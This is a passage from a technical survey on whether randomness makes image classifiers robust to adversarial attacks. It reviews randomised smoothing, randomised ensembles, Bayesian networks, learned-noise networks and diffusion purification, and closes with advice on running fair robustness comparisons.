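Unpredictability can add real robustness. Let *e*(δ, θ) be 1 if the model misclassifies the image with change δ and draw θ, and 0 otherwise. Then

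$$\max_\delta \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[e(\delta,\theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_\delta e(\delta,\theta)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker has to choose one change before the model makes its draw, while on the right the attacker knows the draw and can choose a different change for each. Suppose brightening an image fools the model on half of the draws, darkening it fools the model on the other half, and no change works on draws from both halves. An attacker who knows the draw then wins every time, and one who doesn't wins half the time. So even under perfect attacks, a stochastic model is at least as robust as its fixed-seed versions are on average. This assumes that the attacker gets only one try.

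We would therefore expect the fixed-seed version to score lower whether randomness makes the model more robust or only weakens the attack.

The weakness of the attack probably explains much of the gap in the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. The 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy without any attack, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured at 89.26% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. When they attacked DiffPure using 20 steps of PGD with ten draws per step, its accuracy fell to 55.96%.

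The results for two and three seeds support the same conclusion. Suppose clean accuracy was about 89% and an attacker targeted only one of two known noise patterns. Accuracy would be 67% on that pattern and at most about 89% on the other, for an average of at most about 78%. With three patterns, the average would be at most about 82%. The measured accuracies were higher, at 83% for two seeds and 88% for three, so the attack apparently did worse than targeting a single pattern would have.

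Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that unpredictability also matters. They studied a similar defence, which adds noise once at the start and again during each denoising step. They attacked it on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and varied what the attacker knew.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise only | 45.41% |
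| Denoising noise only | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component. If they fixed only that, their 67% still includes some unpredictability.

Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of the defence's robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports a similar pattern, with 71.9% accuracy under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knows the noise. It counts only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attributes the rest to gradient masking. The genuine robustness comes from compression, as purification with fixed noise shrinks the differences between nearby images, including the attacker's changes, to about a quarter of their size.

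The two papers disagree mostly about what to call the gap. "Gradient masking" is the right name if a single change to the input fools the model on most noise patterns but the attack fails to find it. If no such change exists, not knowing the pattern does put the attacker at a disadvantage. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 known noise patterns and averaged the gradients over them. The loss rose much less than when the attacker knew the exact pattern. However, they used a single FGSM step, which can easily miss a change that works on most patterns.

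For the defence in the table, PGD with one draw per step left 60.25% accuracy. Ten draws per step reduced this to 47.27%, and 200 steps of 20 draws reduced it to 41.02%, so at least 19 points of the original score were due to a weak attack. By the inequality above, the true accuracy is probably between 17% and 41%. It is still unclear how much of that gap is real.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

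Randomised smoothing has a stronger kind of evidence behind it, because it comes with a proof. The proof below is for the majority-vote version, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the network gives the top label with probability *p* > ½, no change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

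The proof works because the noise around an image overlaps heavily with the noise around a slightly changed image. At worst, a change of length *r* reduces the label's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above ½ as long as *r* is less than *R*. With σ = 0.25, the radius *R* is 0.32 for *p* = 0.9 and 0.58 for *p* = 0.99.

In practice we have to estimate *p*. If 100 noisy copies all get the label "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.375. If 100,000 copies all get that label, the certified radius is 0.95.

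This confidence depends on drawing the noise independently of the image. If the model always uses the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker knows them, the attacker can look for an image that those patterns cause the model to mislabel, even though it would nearly always label the image correctly with fresh noise. The 100 copies are no longer a fair sample, so the certificate no longer holds for the fixed-seed version. Lucas and colleagues note that this version should be easier to attack in principle, although their PGD attack did no better against it.

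The overlap also protects a model that answers from one noisy copy. If the noise has σ = 0.5 and the model has a 95% chance of giving the right label, a change of length 0.5 can't lower that chance below 74%. A single fixed noise pattern gives no such guarantee, because the model is then just the underlying network applied to a shifted image. The unpredictability itself clearly provides protection here. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) develops guarantees of this kind using several measures of overlap, and reports 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45% against L2 changes of 0.5.

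Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the two should be reported in separate columns. If model A has 45% certified accuracy and model B has 60% accuracy under PGD, model B could still be less robust, because its true robust accuracy could be 30%.

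The norms often differ as well. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ changes only up to a size of about 2.3/255.

### A game between attacker and defender

Some theorists have used game theory to argue for randomness. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses how to change each image, and one side's loss is the other's gain. As in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player may do worse than one who chooses at random.

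For example, suppose an attack on one image has an L2 budget of 1, and two classifiers each look at a different pixel. Classifier A is correct while 0.8 + δ₁ is positive, and classifier B is correct while 0.8 + δ₂ is positive. The mixture picks A or B with equal probability.

| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | A | B | Random mixture | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | wrong | correct | 50% | correct |
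| (0, −1) | correct | wrong | 50% | correct |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | correct | correct | 100% | correct |

Each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 0% on this image. Fooling both at once would take a change of length 1.13, which is over the budget, so the mixture has a robust accuracy of 50%. But no change within the budget fools the deterministic classifier that averages the two scores.

Averaging logits isn't always better than choosing a classifier at random. Suppose classifier A is robust on one half of the images and classifier B on the other half, and under attack whichever classifier is wrong always has the larger score. Averaging then gives 0% robust accuracy, while an equal random mixture gives at least 50%. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* explains that a random mixture can't be less robust than its worst member, but averaging logits has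 no such guarantee.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove a much more general result in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. In their game, the attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each image changed (in another version, the penalty depends on the size of the change). They show that for any deterministic classifier and any deterministic attack, at least one side would do better by switching strategy. They also show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture does strictly better against the best deterministic attack.

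The mixture uses *h*₁ with probability α and otherwise *h*₂, the best classifier against the optimal attack on *h*₁. This helps by reducing what the attacker gains. Suppose α = 0.9 and each attack carries a penalty of λ = 0.2. Against *h*₁ alone, attacking an image close to its boundary guarantees an error, for a net gain of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Against the mixture, the same attack works only when the model picks *h*₁, so the net gain falls to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The attacker doesn't exploit the weak points of *h*₂, because doing so gains only 0.1 and incurs the 0.2 penalty.

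The theorem requires α to be greater than 1 − λ, which makes the penalty for those new attacks larger than the attacker's gain from them. As the penalty λ approaches zero, the weight on *h*₂ must also approach zero, and the guaranteed advantage disappears. An ordinary robustness test does not penalise changes within the budget, so the theorem gives little indication of whether a mixture would score better on such a test.

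### Randomised ensembles under attack

Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a defence called boosted adversarial training. They adversarially trained one network, then trained a second network normally on adversarial images made against the first. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks that took both networks into account:

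| Model | Clean | PGD, L∞ 0.031 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 0.4 | L2 0.6 | L2 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| Random mixture | 80% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 53% |

The mixture looks far more robust, especially at larger budgets. The attack averaged exactly over both networks, so the gain can't be due to sampling noise.

But Dbouk and Shanbhag show in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that even an exact average can be the wrong target for an attack. In the two-pixel example, the change that most increases the average cross-entropy loss is (−0.71, −0.71), which brings both classifiers close to an error but fools neither. A tester using PGD on the average loss would report 100% robust accuracy for a mixture whose true robust accuracy is 50%. Neither more draws nor more restarts would help. In one of their tests, ten restarts raised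 measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%, because they found changes that had a higher average loss but fooled the networks less often.

Their attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time. For each, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the current change to cross it. It keeps the new change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. In the example, ARC would fool A but be unable to fool B as well, giving the correct expected accuracy of 50%.

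Dbouk and Shanbhag retrained the defence on several architectures. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Architecture | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under ARC, every mixture was less robust than the single network. The best choice was to use the first network all the time.

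A short calculation could have shown that the 61.10% was too high. The ResNet-20 mixture used its first network about 90% of the time, and the second network had almost no robustness. On the 45.66% of images where the first network withstood PGD, an attacker can fool the second and leave at most 90% accuracy. On the rest, the attacker can fool the first and leave at most 10%. Accuracy over all the images is therefore at most 0.4566 × 0.9 + 0.5434 × 0.1, or about 46.5%.

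Mixing networks with different weaknesses didn't solve the problem either. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a mixture of three networks trained to differ in this way. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images made against the others, but changes aimed at several networks at once often fooled them. The mixture kept 43.36% accuracy under PGD on the average loss but only 14.88% under ARC.

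### When a deterministic classifier does as well

With two classes and no penalty for attacking, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues published this result in 2023. To see why it holds, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the random model answers "cat". For any threshold τ between 0 and 1, we can define a deterministic classifier that answers "cat" whenever *p*(*x*) is greater than τ.

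Suppose the attacker can lower *p* for a cat image to 0.7 but no lower. The random model is then correct 70% of the time. The threshold classifier is correct if τ is below 0.7 and wrong otherwise, so if τ is chosen uniformly at random, it is also correct 70% of the time. The same holds for every image, including the dogs. Averaged over τ, the threshold classifiers therefore have exactly the random model's robust accuracy, so at least one of them must do as well or better.

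This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because they penalise their attacker for each change to an input. The attacker takes the penalty against a deterministic classifier only when the attack is certain to succeed, but has to take it against a random one before knowing whether the attack will work.

The threshold argument doesn't apply directly to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The deterministic classifier also needs an accurate estimate of *p*(*x*), which could take thousands of draws, so a random model that predicts from one draw may need less computation to reach a given level of robustness.

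*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a related result that needs only a finite number of draws. The method fixes a set of random values in advance and classifies every input by a majority vote of the predictions those values produce. With high probability, this deterministic classifier does nearly as well under attack as the random one, provided the number of values grows with the logarithm of the number of the attacker's options.

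That can still be a lot of draws. At the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, the attacker can choose from up to 17³⁰⁷² images (natural logarithm about 8,700). If a draw has at least a 0.9 probability of being correct on each image, a standard bound guarantees that about 27,000 fixed draws are enough for the vote to be correct on every image. Lucas and colleagues needed only about five draws for the fixed-seed version to match randomised smoothing under PGD, but PGD tries only a tiny fraction of those images.

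## How reported robustness held up in three families of stochastic model

Papers have reported high robustness on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for three families of stochastic model: dropout and Bayesian networks, networks that learn how much noise to add to themselves, and purification by diffusion models. Later tests found almost no robustness in ordinary Bayesian networks. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, kept roughly two thirds of the accuracy first reported for it. There is less evidence on learned noise, and it is harder to interpret.

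### Dropout as a detector

Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left it on at test time to detect adversarial examples. They ran each image through the network *T* = 50 times and measured how much the output probabilities *p*₁, …, *p<sub>T</sub>* varied:

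$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|p_t\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big\|_2^2$$

If every draw assigns probability 1 to "cat", *U* is 0. If half the draws assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assign it to "dog", *U* is 0.5. The detector flags images with a high *U*.

At first this looked promising. Adversarial images from the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had a higher *U* than the originals in 98.5% of cases on MNIST and 92.9% on CIFAR-10. A combined detector used both *U* and a measure of how typical the image's internal representation was. It ranked a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

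One of their own results pointed to a weakness. They ran the basic iterative method in two ways, either stopping as soon as the label changed or continuing far past that point. On CIFAR-10, *U* rose in 83.4% of cases with early stopping, but in only 4.0% when the attack continued. Once the attack had pushed an image far into the region the model assigned to the wrong class, the draws usually agreed with one another more than they had on the original image. The combined detector still caught most of these images, but only because of its other measure, which the Carlini-Wagner attack later fooled on CIFAR-10.

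Carlini and Wagner included the dropout detector in their 2017 study of ten detection schemes. On MNIST it caught 96% of adversarial examples from FGSM and JSMA, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. It caught 75% of high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples that weren't designed to evade it.

Their first attempt to evade it treated "detected" as an eleventh class and ran the usual attack on the enlarged classifier. This mostly failed. *U* depends on probabilities instead of logits, so the size of the loss varied too much for any single value of *c* to work. They then dropped *U* from the attack altogether. They drew *K* fixed networks, each with different neurons switched off, and added up the ordinary logit penalties:

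$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If all *K* networks confidently predict the target label, a newly drawn network probably will too. The draws then agree, so *U* falls even though the attack does not compute it. This version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Dropout did increase the distortion the attack needed, from a mean L2 distance of 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner first reported a 95% increase and later an increase by a factor of about five, to 1.1. That is more than twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so testing the detector with this attack at that budget could have made it look quite strong. They considered dropout the most effective of the ten schemes on MNIST.

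The extra distortion also made the images transfer better to other models. An attacker who doesn't know which neurons the model will switch off is in much the same position as one who doesn't know the model's weights. On MNIST, 90% of the adversarial images also fooled a second network trained on different data, and adding a further 15% distortion raised this to 98%.

### Bayesian networks and vanishing gradients

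Ordinary training produces one set of weights, while Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over sets of weights, called the posterior, which gives higher probability to those that explain the training data well. To classify an image, the model draws several networks from the posterior and averages their outputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples the posterior accurately but needs a great deal of computation for large networks. Variational inference needs less because it fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and dropout can also serve as an approximation that needs little computation.

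Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such models to be robust. Their argument assumes unlimited training data and an unlimited number of neurons:

1. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values.
2. Every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so the loss is flat along this surface. It can change only when the image leaves the surface.
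3. For almost every image, if one network's loss has slope *v* in a direction off the surface, another network fits the data equally well and has slope −*v*.
4. If the prior doesn't favour either network, both are equally likely, and the slopes cancel on average.

The expected gradient at a real image is therefore zero:

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \big\rangle_{p(w|D)} = 0$$

FGSM would then have no direction to follow, but a zero gradient doesn't rule out adversarial examples. For example, a loss that grows as 50δ² has zero slope at the original image but rises by 4.5 at δ = 0.3. The theorem also covers only points on the surface, so PGD could find a useful gradient by starting from a random point nearby.

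Carbone and colleagues also acknowledge that no real network reaches the theoretical limit, and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes. They point out that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a very small gradient can still guide the attack.

They therefore compared FGSM and PGD with an attack that changes every pixel by ε in a random direction. They used 500 images per dataset, ε = 0.1 and 250 networks per gradient. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

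| Model | Random signs | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random sign perturbations lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. They are probably right, but this result is also a classic symptom of gradient masking. The first model's robust accuracy can't be above 85%, because random noise reduced its accuracy to that level. Its reported accuracy under PGD was 97%, even though PGD should be a far stronger attack than random noise.

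A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reported resistance to gradient-free attacks as well. If confirmed, this would be good evidence against gradient masking.

### Attacking Bayes

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind both papers and found three faults in the attacks. One was that the code averaged the gradients of separate networks, which is usually a weaker attack than taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Another was that the logits were so large that many gradients rounded to zero, as in defensive distillation.

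The third fault was a double softmax. The networks already returned probabilities, and the loss function applied softmax to them again. With ten classes, the second softmax limits the correct class's probability to between about 0.09 and 0.23, so the cross-entropy loss can rise by at most 1, however wrong the network becomes. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in all the earlier work they re-examined, including a 2018 paper on detecting adversarial examples with dropout.

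After they corrected the faults, the robustness disappeared:

| MNIST model | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The original tests used ε = 0.1. If Feng and colleagues used their usual MNIST budget of 0.3 for the corrected tests, part of the fall comes from the larger budget. They dispute the claim that these experiments support the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

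They also re-tested a Bayesian defence from 2021 whose evaluation had computed each gradient on a single randomly chosen network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, attacking the average prediction with more standard settings lowered the defence's accuracy from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM, and from 3.6% to 0.04% under 15 steps of PGD.

Their own experiments give one of the cleanest published comparisons of stochastic and deterministic models. They trained the same architecture in several ways and attacked each version with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. The attack averaged ten draws per step, and the models averaged 100 draws per answer. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

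| ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference over weights | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Variational inference over functions | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Deterministic | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

Under FGSM, the best Bayesian network appears almost 20 points more robust than the deterministic one, but under PGD the gap is less than half a point. All four networks score below the 10% that random guessing would give, and Feng and colleagues believe a more carefully tuned attack would bring them close to zero.

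None of the networks had adversarial training, so this comparison doesn't show whether Bayesian averaging adds anything to a model that is already robust. The researchers could run HMC only on a small network with about 100,000 parameters, which had 0.57% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with 1.10% for its deterministic counterpart. A larger HMC network might behave differently, though nothing in these results suggests that it would.

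### Uncertainty as a target

Defenders of Bayesian models can reply that a wrong answer matters less if the model's uncertainty is high. Feng and colleagues therefore mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. In their idealised calculation, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejects clean images first 12.5%.

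Their strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to fool the classifier and another 40 to lower its uncertainty. Against dropout on CIFAR-10, the detection score was 77.0% under FGSM, 22.9% under PGD and 19.7% under PGD+. Ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, was therefore enough to make adversarial images look more trustworthy than clean ones. Feinman and colleagues had recorded the same effect when they let an iterative attack continue past the decision boundary.

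The HMC network was more robust on MNIST, where it scored 60.2% under PGD+, still above chance. On FashionMNIST its score fell to 41.3%.

More recent work attacks uncertainty directly. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose a target value *G* for any average prediction μ, such as a probability or an expected payoff. The attack minimises (μ(*x'*) − *G*)², whose gradient is

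$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G\big)\,\nabla_{x'}\mu(x')$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior. If the attacker estimates them from the same draws, the errors in the two estimates can be correlated, which biases the product. Arce and colleagues use a separate set of draws for each factor, which removes the bias even when both sets are small. A second attack steers the whole distribution of predictions, so the attacker can choose how uncertain the model appears.

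As of 2026, little experimental evidence supports the claim that Bayesian averaging alone protects a network. Adversarial training is more promising. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked images with added Gaussian noise, or on a mixture of attacks, and tests them with 50 steps of PGD and with PGD+. A fair test would also need a deterministic network trained in the same way.

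### Networks that learn their own noise

Instead of deriving the randomness from Bayes' rule, a network can learn how much noise to use. In 2019, Zhezhi He and colleagues introduced parametric noise injection, which replaces a weight or activation *v* with

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise with the same spread as the layer's values, and training adjusts α. Learn2Perturb (2020) trains separate modules that add noise to the activations. Weight-covariance alignment (2021) learns noise that is correlated between neurons and adjusts the classifier's weights to match it.

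Parametric noise injection also uses adversarial training. On a small CIFAR-10 network, adding the noise raised accuracy under seven steps of PGD from 39.1% to 45.9%. Both versions had adversarial training, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but seven steps are very few for a stochastic model. A longer attack could plausibly erase the 6.8-point gain, which is smaller than the 13 points that Liu and colleagues removed from a purification defence just by averaging ten draws per step instead of one.

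Khan, Sha and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, reported a much larger effect without adversarial training. Each weight in their network has its own normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. Left alone, training tends to remove the noise. For linear regression with random weights *w* of mean μ and covariance Σ, the expected error is

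$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - Xw\|^2 = \|y - X\mu\|^2 + \|X\Sigma^{1/2}\|^2$$

The second term is smallest when there is no noise at all. Khan and colleagues therefore set a minimum variance and raised it whenever accuracy stopped improving. They tested small MNIST networks with FGSM, DeepFool and LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels without using gradients:

| MNIST network | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | LocalSearch |
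|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise that shrinks during training | 97.55% | 4.61% | 3.87% | 2.85% |
| Random connections dropped | 97.95% | 45.9% | 45.48% | 26.53% |
| Learned noise with a minimum variance | 97.87% | 94.86% | 78.42% | 88.89% |

The zeros in the first row suggest that the attacks had no fixed budget. Khan and colleagues describe a common version of FGSM that raises ε until the label changes, and DeepFool also runs until it succeeds. Such attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a stochastic network often classifies the image correctly on its next draw, as it does with Carlini-Wagner images made at κ = 0. The paper gives no budgets or distortions, so we can't tell how far the attacks moved the images.

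Khan and colleagues mention that averaging several predictions may improve clean accuracy but makes the network less robust, so they use a single draw. We would expect this if the adversarial images already fool the average network and are classified correctly only because of the noise in individual draws. An attacker who moved each image slightly further would probably succeed on most draws.

*Exploring the Back Alleys* makes a more direct comparison, with a network whose weights and activations take only two values. The deterministic version sets each value by the sign of the input, while the stochastic version draws it at random with a probability that depends on the input. The table shows attack success rates. The stochastic network averages ten predictions for each answer. The boundary attack uses only the predicted labels.

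| Attack | MNIST, deterministic | MNIST, stochastic | CIFAR-10, deterministic | CIFAR-10, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, ε = 32/255 | 100% | 59.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 98.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Boundary attack | 98.0% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 44.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the stochastic network looks fairly robust under the Carlini-Wagner attack but has almost no robustness under the simpler basic iterative method. The paper's explanation is that Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack are designed to stay close to the decision boundary, which moves with each random draw, while the basic iterative method is not designed to stay close to it.

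The set-up also favoured the stochastic network. The Carlini-Wagner attack searched for the best *c* on deterministic networks but used a fixed *c* of 10 on stochastic ones. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.6% for the deterministic version and only 64.7% for the stochastic one. The success rates don't reflect this gap because they cover only images that the network first classified correctly. The iterative attack, however, had four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so we can't infer from its 99.8% what would happen at 8/255.

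One of the deterministic results looks faulty too. The mean distortion of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST is zero to the precision reported, which would mean that almost invisible changes fooled the network 98% of the time. The gap on MNIST under the iterative attack may be real, but finding out would take a test with more draws and smaller steps.

Some comparisons of stochastic and deterministic models don't test adversarial attacks, even when they use the term. In *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) train a classifier whose internal state settles into a different stable pattern for each class. They find that a stochastic version, with noise that fades as the state approaches a pattern, copes better with "random adversarial attacks". These attacks corrupt the image at random, so resisting them is little evidence of robustness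 against an attacker who uses the gradient to choose each change.

### Purification by diffusion models

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, purifies images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in many small steps. Before the denoising starts, it adds enough Gaussian noise to drown out the attacker's changes:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

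where η is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, that is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to pixels between 0 and 1, more than five times the attacker's budget of 0.031. With less noise, more of the attack would survive. With more, the model might clean up the image so thoroughly that it changed the class.

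The gradient is hard to compute because it must pass back through every denoising step. Backpropagation normally keeps each step's intermediate values in memory, so if one step needs 1 GB, 100 steps need 100 GB. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This method needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

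Another solution is checkpointing, which saves only the image between steps and recomputes the other values during the gradient calculation. The gradient is exact apart from rounding, but each denoising step must run twice. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 gradients, or 800,000 runs of the denoising network for a single image. Many tests of DiffPure therefore use only about 500 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

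Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. In 2023, Lee and Kim reduced accuracy to 46.8% by backpropagating directly through a shortened version of the purification and using PGD with gradients averaged over many draws. The table lists these results with later ones, including those of Du and colleagues for a continuous diffusion defence of the same type.

| Test | Attack | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
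|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | one draw | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, averaged gradients | one draw | 46.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | PGD | average over ten draws | 52.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | PGD | all ten draws correct | 31.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | AutoAttack, more accurate gradients | majority of ten draws | 39.5% |
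| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | AutoAttack, more accurate gradients | all ten draws correct | 17.2% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, full gradients | one draw | 43.5% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, full gradients | average of 50 draws | 41.8% |

The later results range from 17% to 53%, but much of that range comes from differences in scoring. Single draws are correct on about 44% to 53% of attacked images, and combining many draws into one answer gives about 40% to 42%. The figure falls as low as 17% only when all ten draws must be correct. These results are upper bounds and come from different attacks, so the table can't show exactly how much of the original 70.6% came from inaccurate gradients and how much from too little averaging.

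Defenders have responded by changing the purification. Lee and Kim proposed purifying the image several times with increasing noise, which kept about 56% accuracy under their own attack. Liu and colleagues added adversarial changes to the images used to train the diffusion model. The majority vote that Kassis and colleagues recommend leaves DiffPure unchanged, but with ten draws it takes ten times as much computation per prediction.

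Purification has held up much better than Bayesian averaging. In fixed-noise tests by Liu and colleagues, a defence similar to purification kept about 17% accuracy even when the attacker knew all the noise in advance. Bayesian networks fell to about 5% against an attacker who didn't know the random draws.

DiffPure compares less well with deterministic models. Its single-draw accuracy is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained network in 2017, although DiffPure classifies slightly more clean images correctly. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used a very large amount of computation to train a deterministic CIFAR-10 network that kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. That network classifies an image in a single pass, while DiffPure needs about a hundred denoising steps before it can classify one.

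## How to run and report a fair comparison

Many of the results above come from different papers, which used different test images, attacks and scoring rules. A gap of several points between two such results may have nothing to do with the models. A fair comparison uses the same test for every model, fixes the rules in advance, and uses the strongest possible attack against each model.

### Fix the rules first

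The tester starts by defining the threat model: the norm, ε, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. The tester should then choose the rule for counting an answer as correct, and write it down before running any attack. The rule should match how the model will work in practice and apply to both clean and attacked images.

Both models need the same threat model. Carlini and colleagues call it meaningless to compare a defence against L∞ changes with one against L0 changes. They add that an attack outside a defence's stated budget can be useful research but doesn't refute the robustness claimed within that budget. If a stochastic model is said to be robust to L2 changes of up to 0.5, the natural comparison is a deterministic network trained for the same norm and budget.

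### Choose matched baselines

A fair comparison needs at least three deterministic baselines with the same architecture and training data as the stochastic model. An ordinary network shows how robust the architecture is without any defence. A network trained with the same noise but tested without it shows how much of the stochastic model's robustness comes from training. An adversarially trained network shows whether a deterministic defence would have done better.

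Adversarially trained networks vary enormously, so a weak one makes almost any defence look good. These are CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 from RobustBench in April 2026:

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, new loss function | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
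| WideResNet-34-10, same loss function | none | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| PreActResNet-18, trained on generated data | 100 million | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| PreActResNet-18, fast training by Wong and colleagues | none | 83.34% | 43.21% |

The last two networks have the same architecture, but their robust accuracies differ by 15 points. A stochastic model with 50% robust accuracy would score higher than one and lower than the other. The second and third rows suggest that extra data can add about 10 points, although the architectures also differ slightly. A stochastic model trained on 20 million synthetic images therefore needs a deterministic baseline trained on the same images.

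The first row was the best known result on the list. Another network scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but attacks using BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Comparisons should use the lowest accuracy found for each model, even if the original paper reported a higher one.

A fair comparison also needs models with matching clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average, with gaps from 0.11 to 15.76 points. If a stochastic model has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, and a deterministic one has 84% and 47%, neither is better on both measures.

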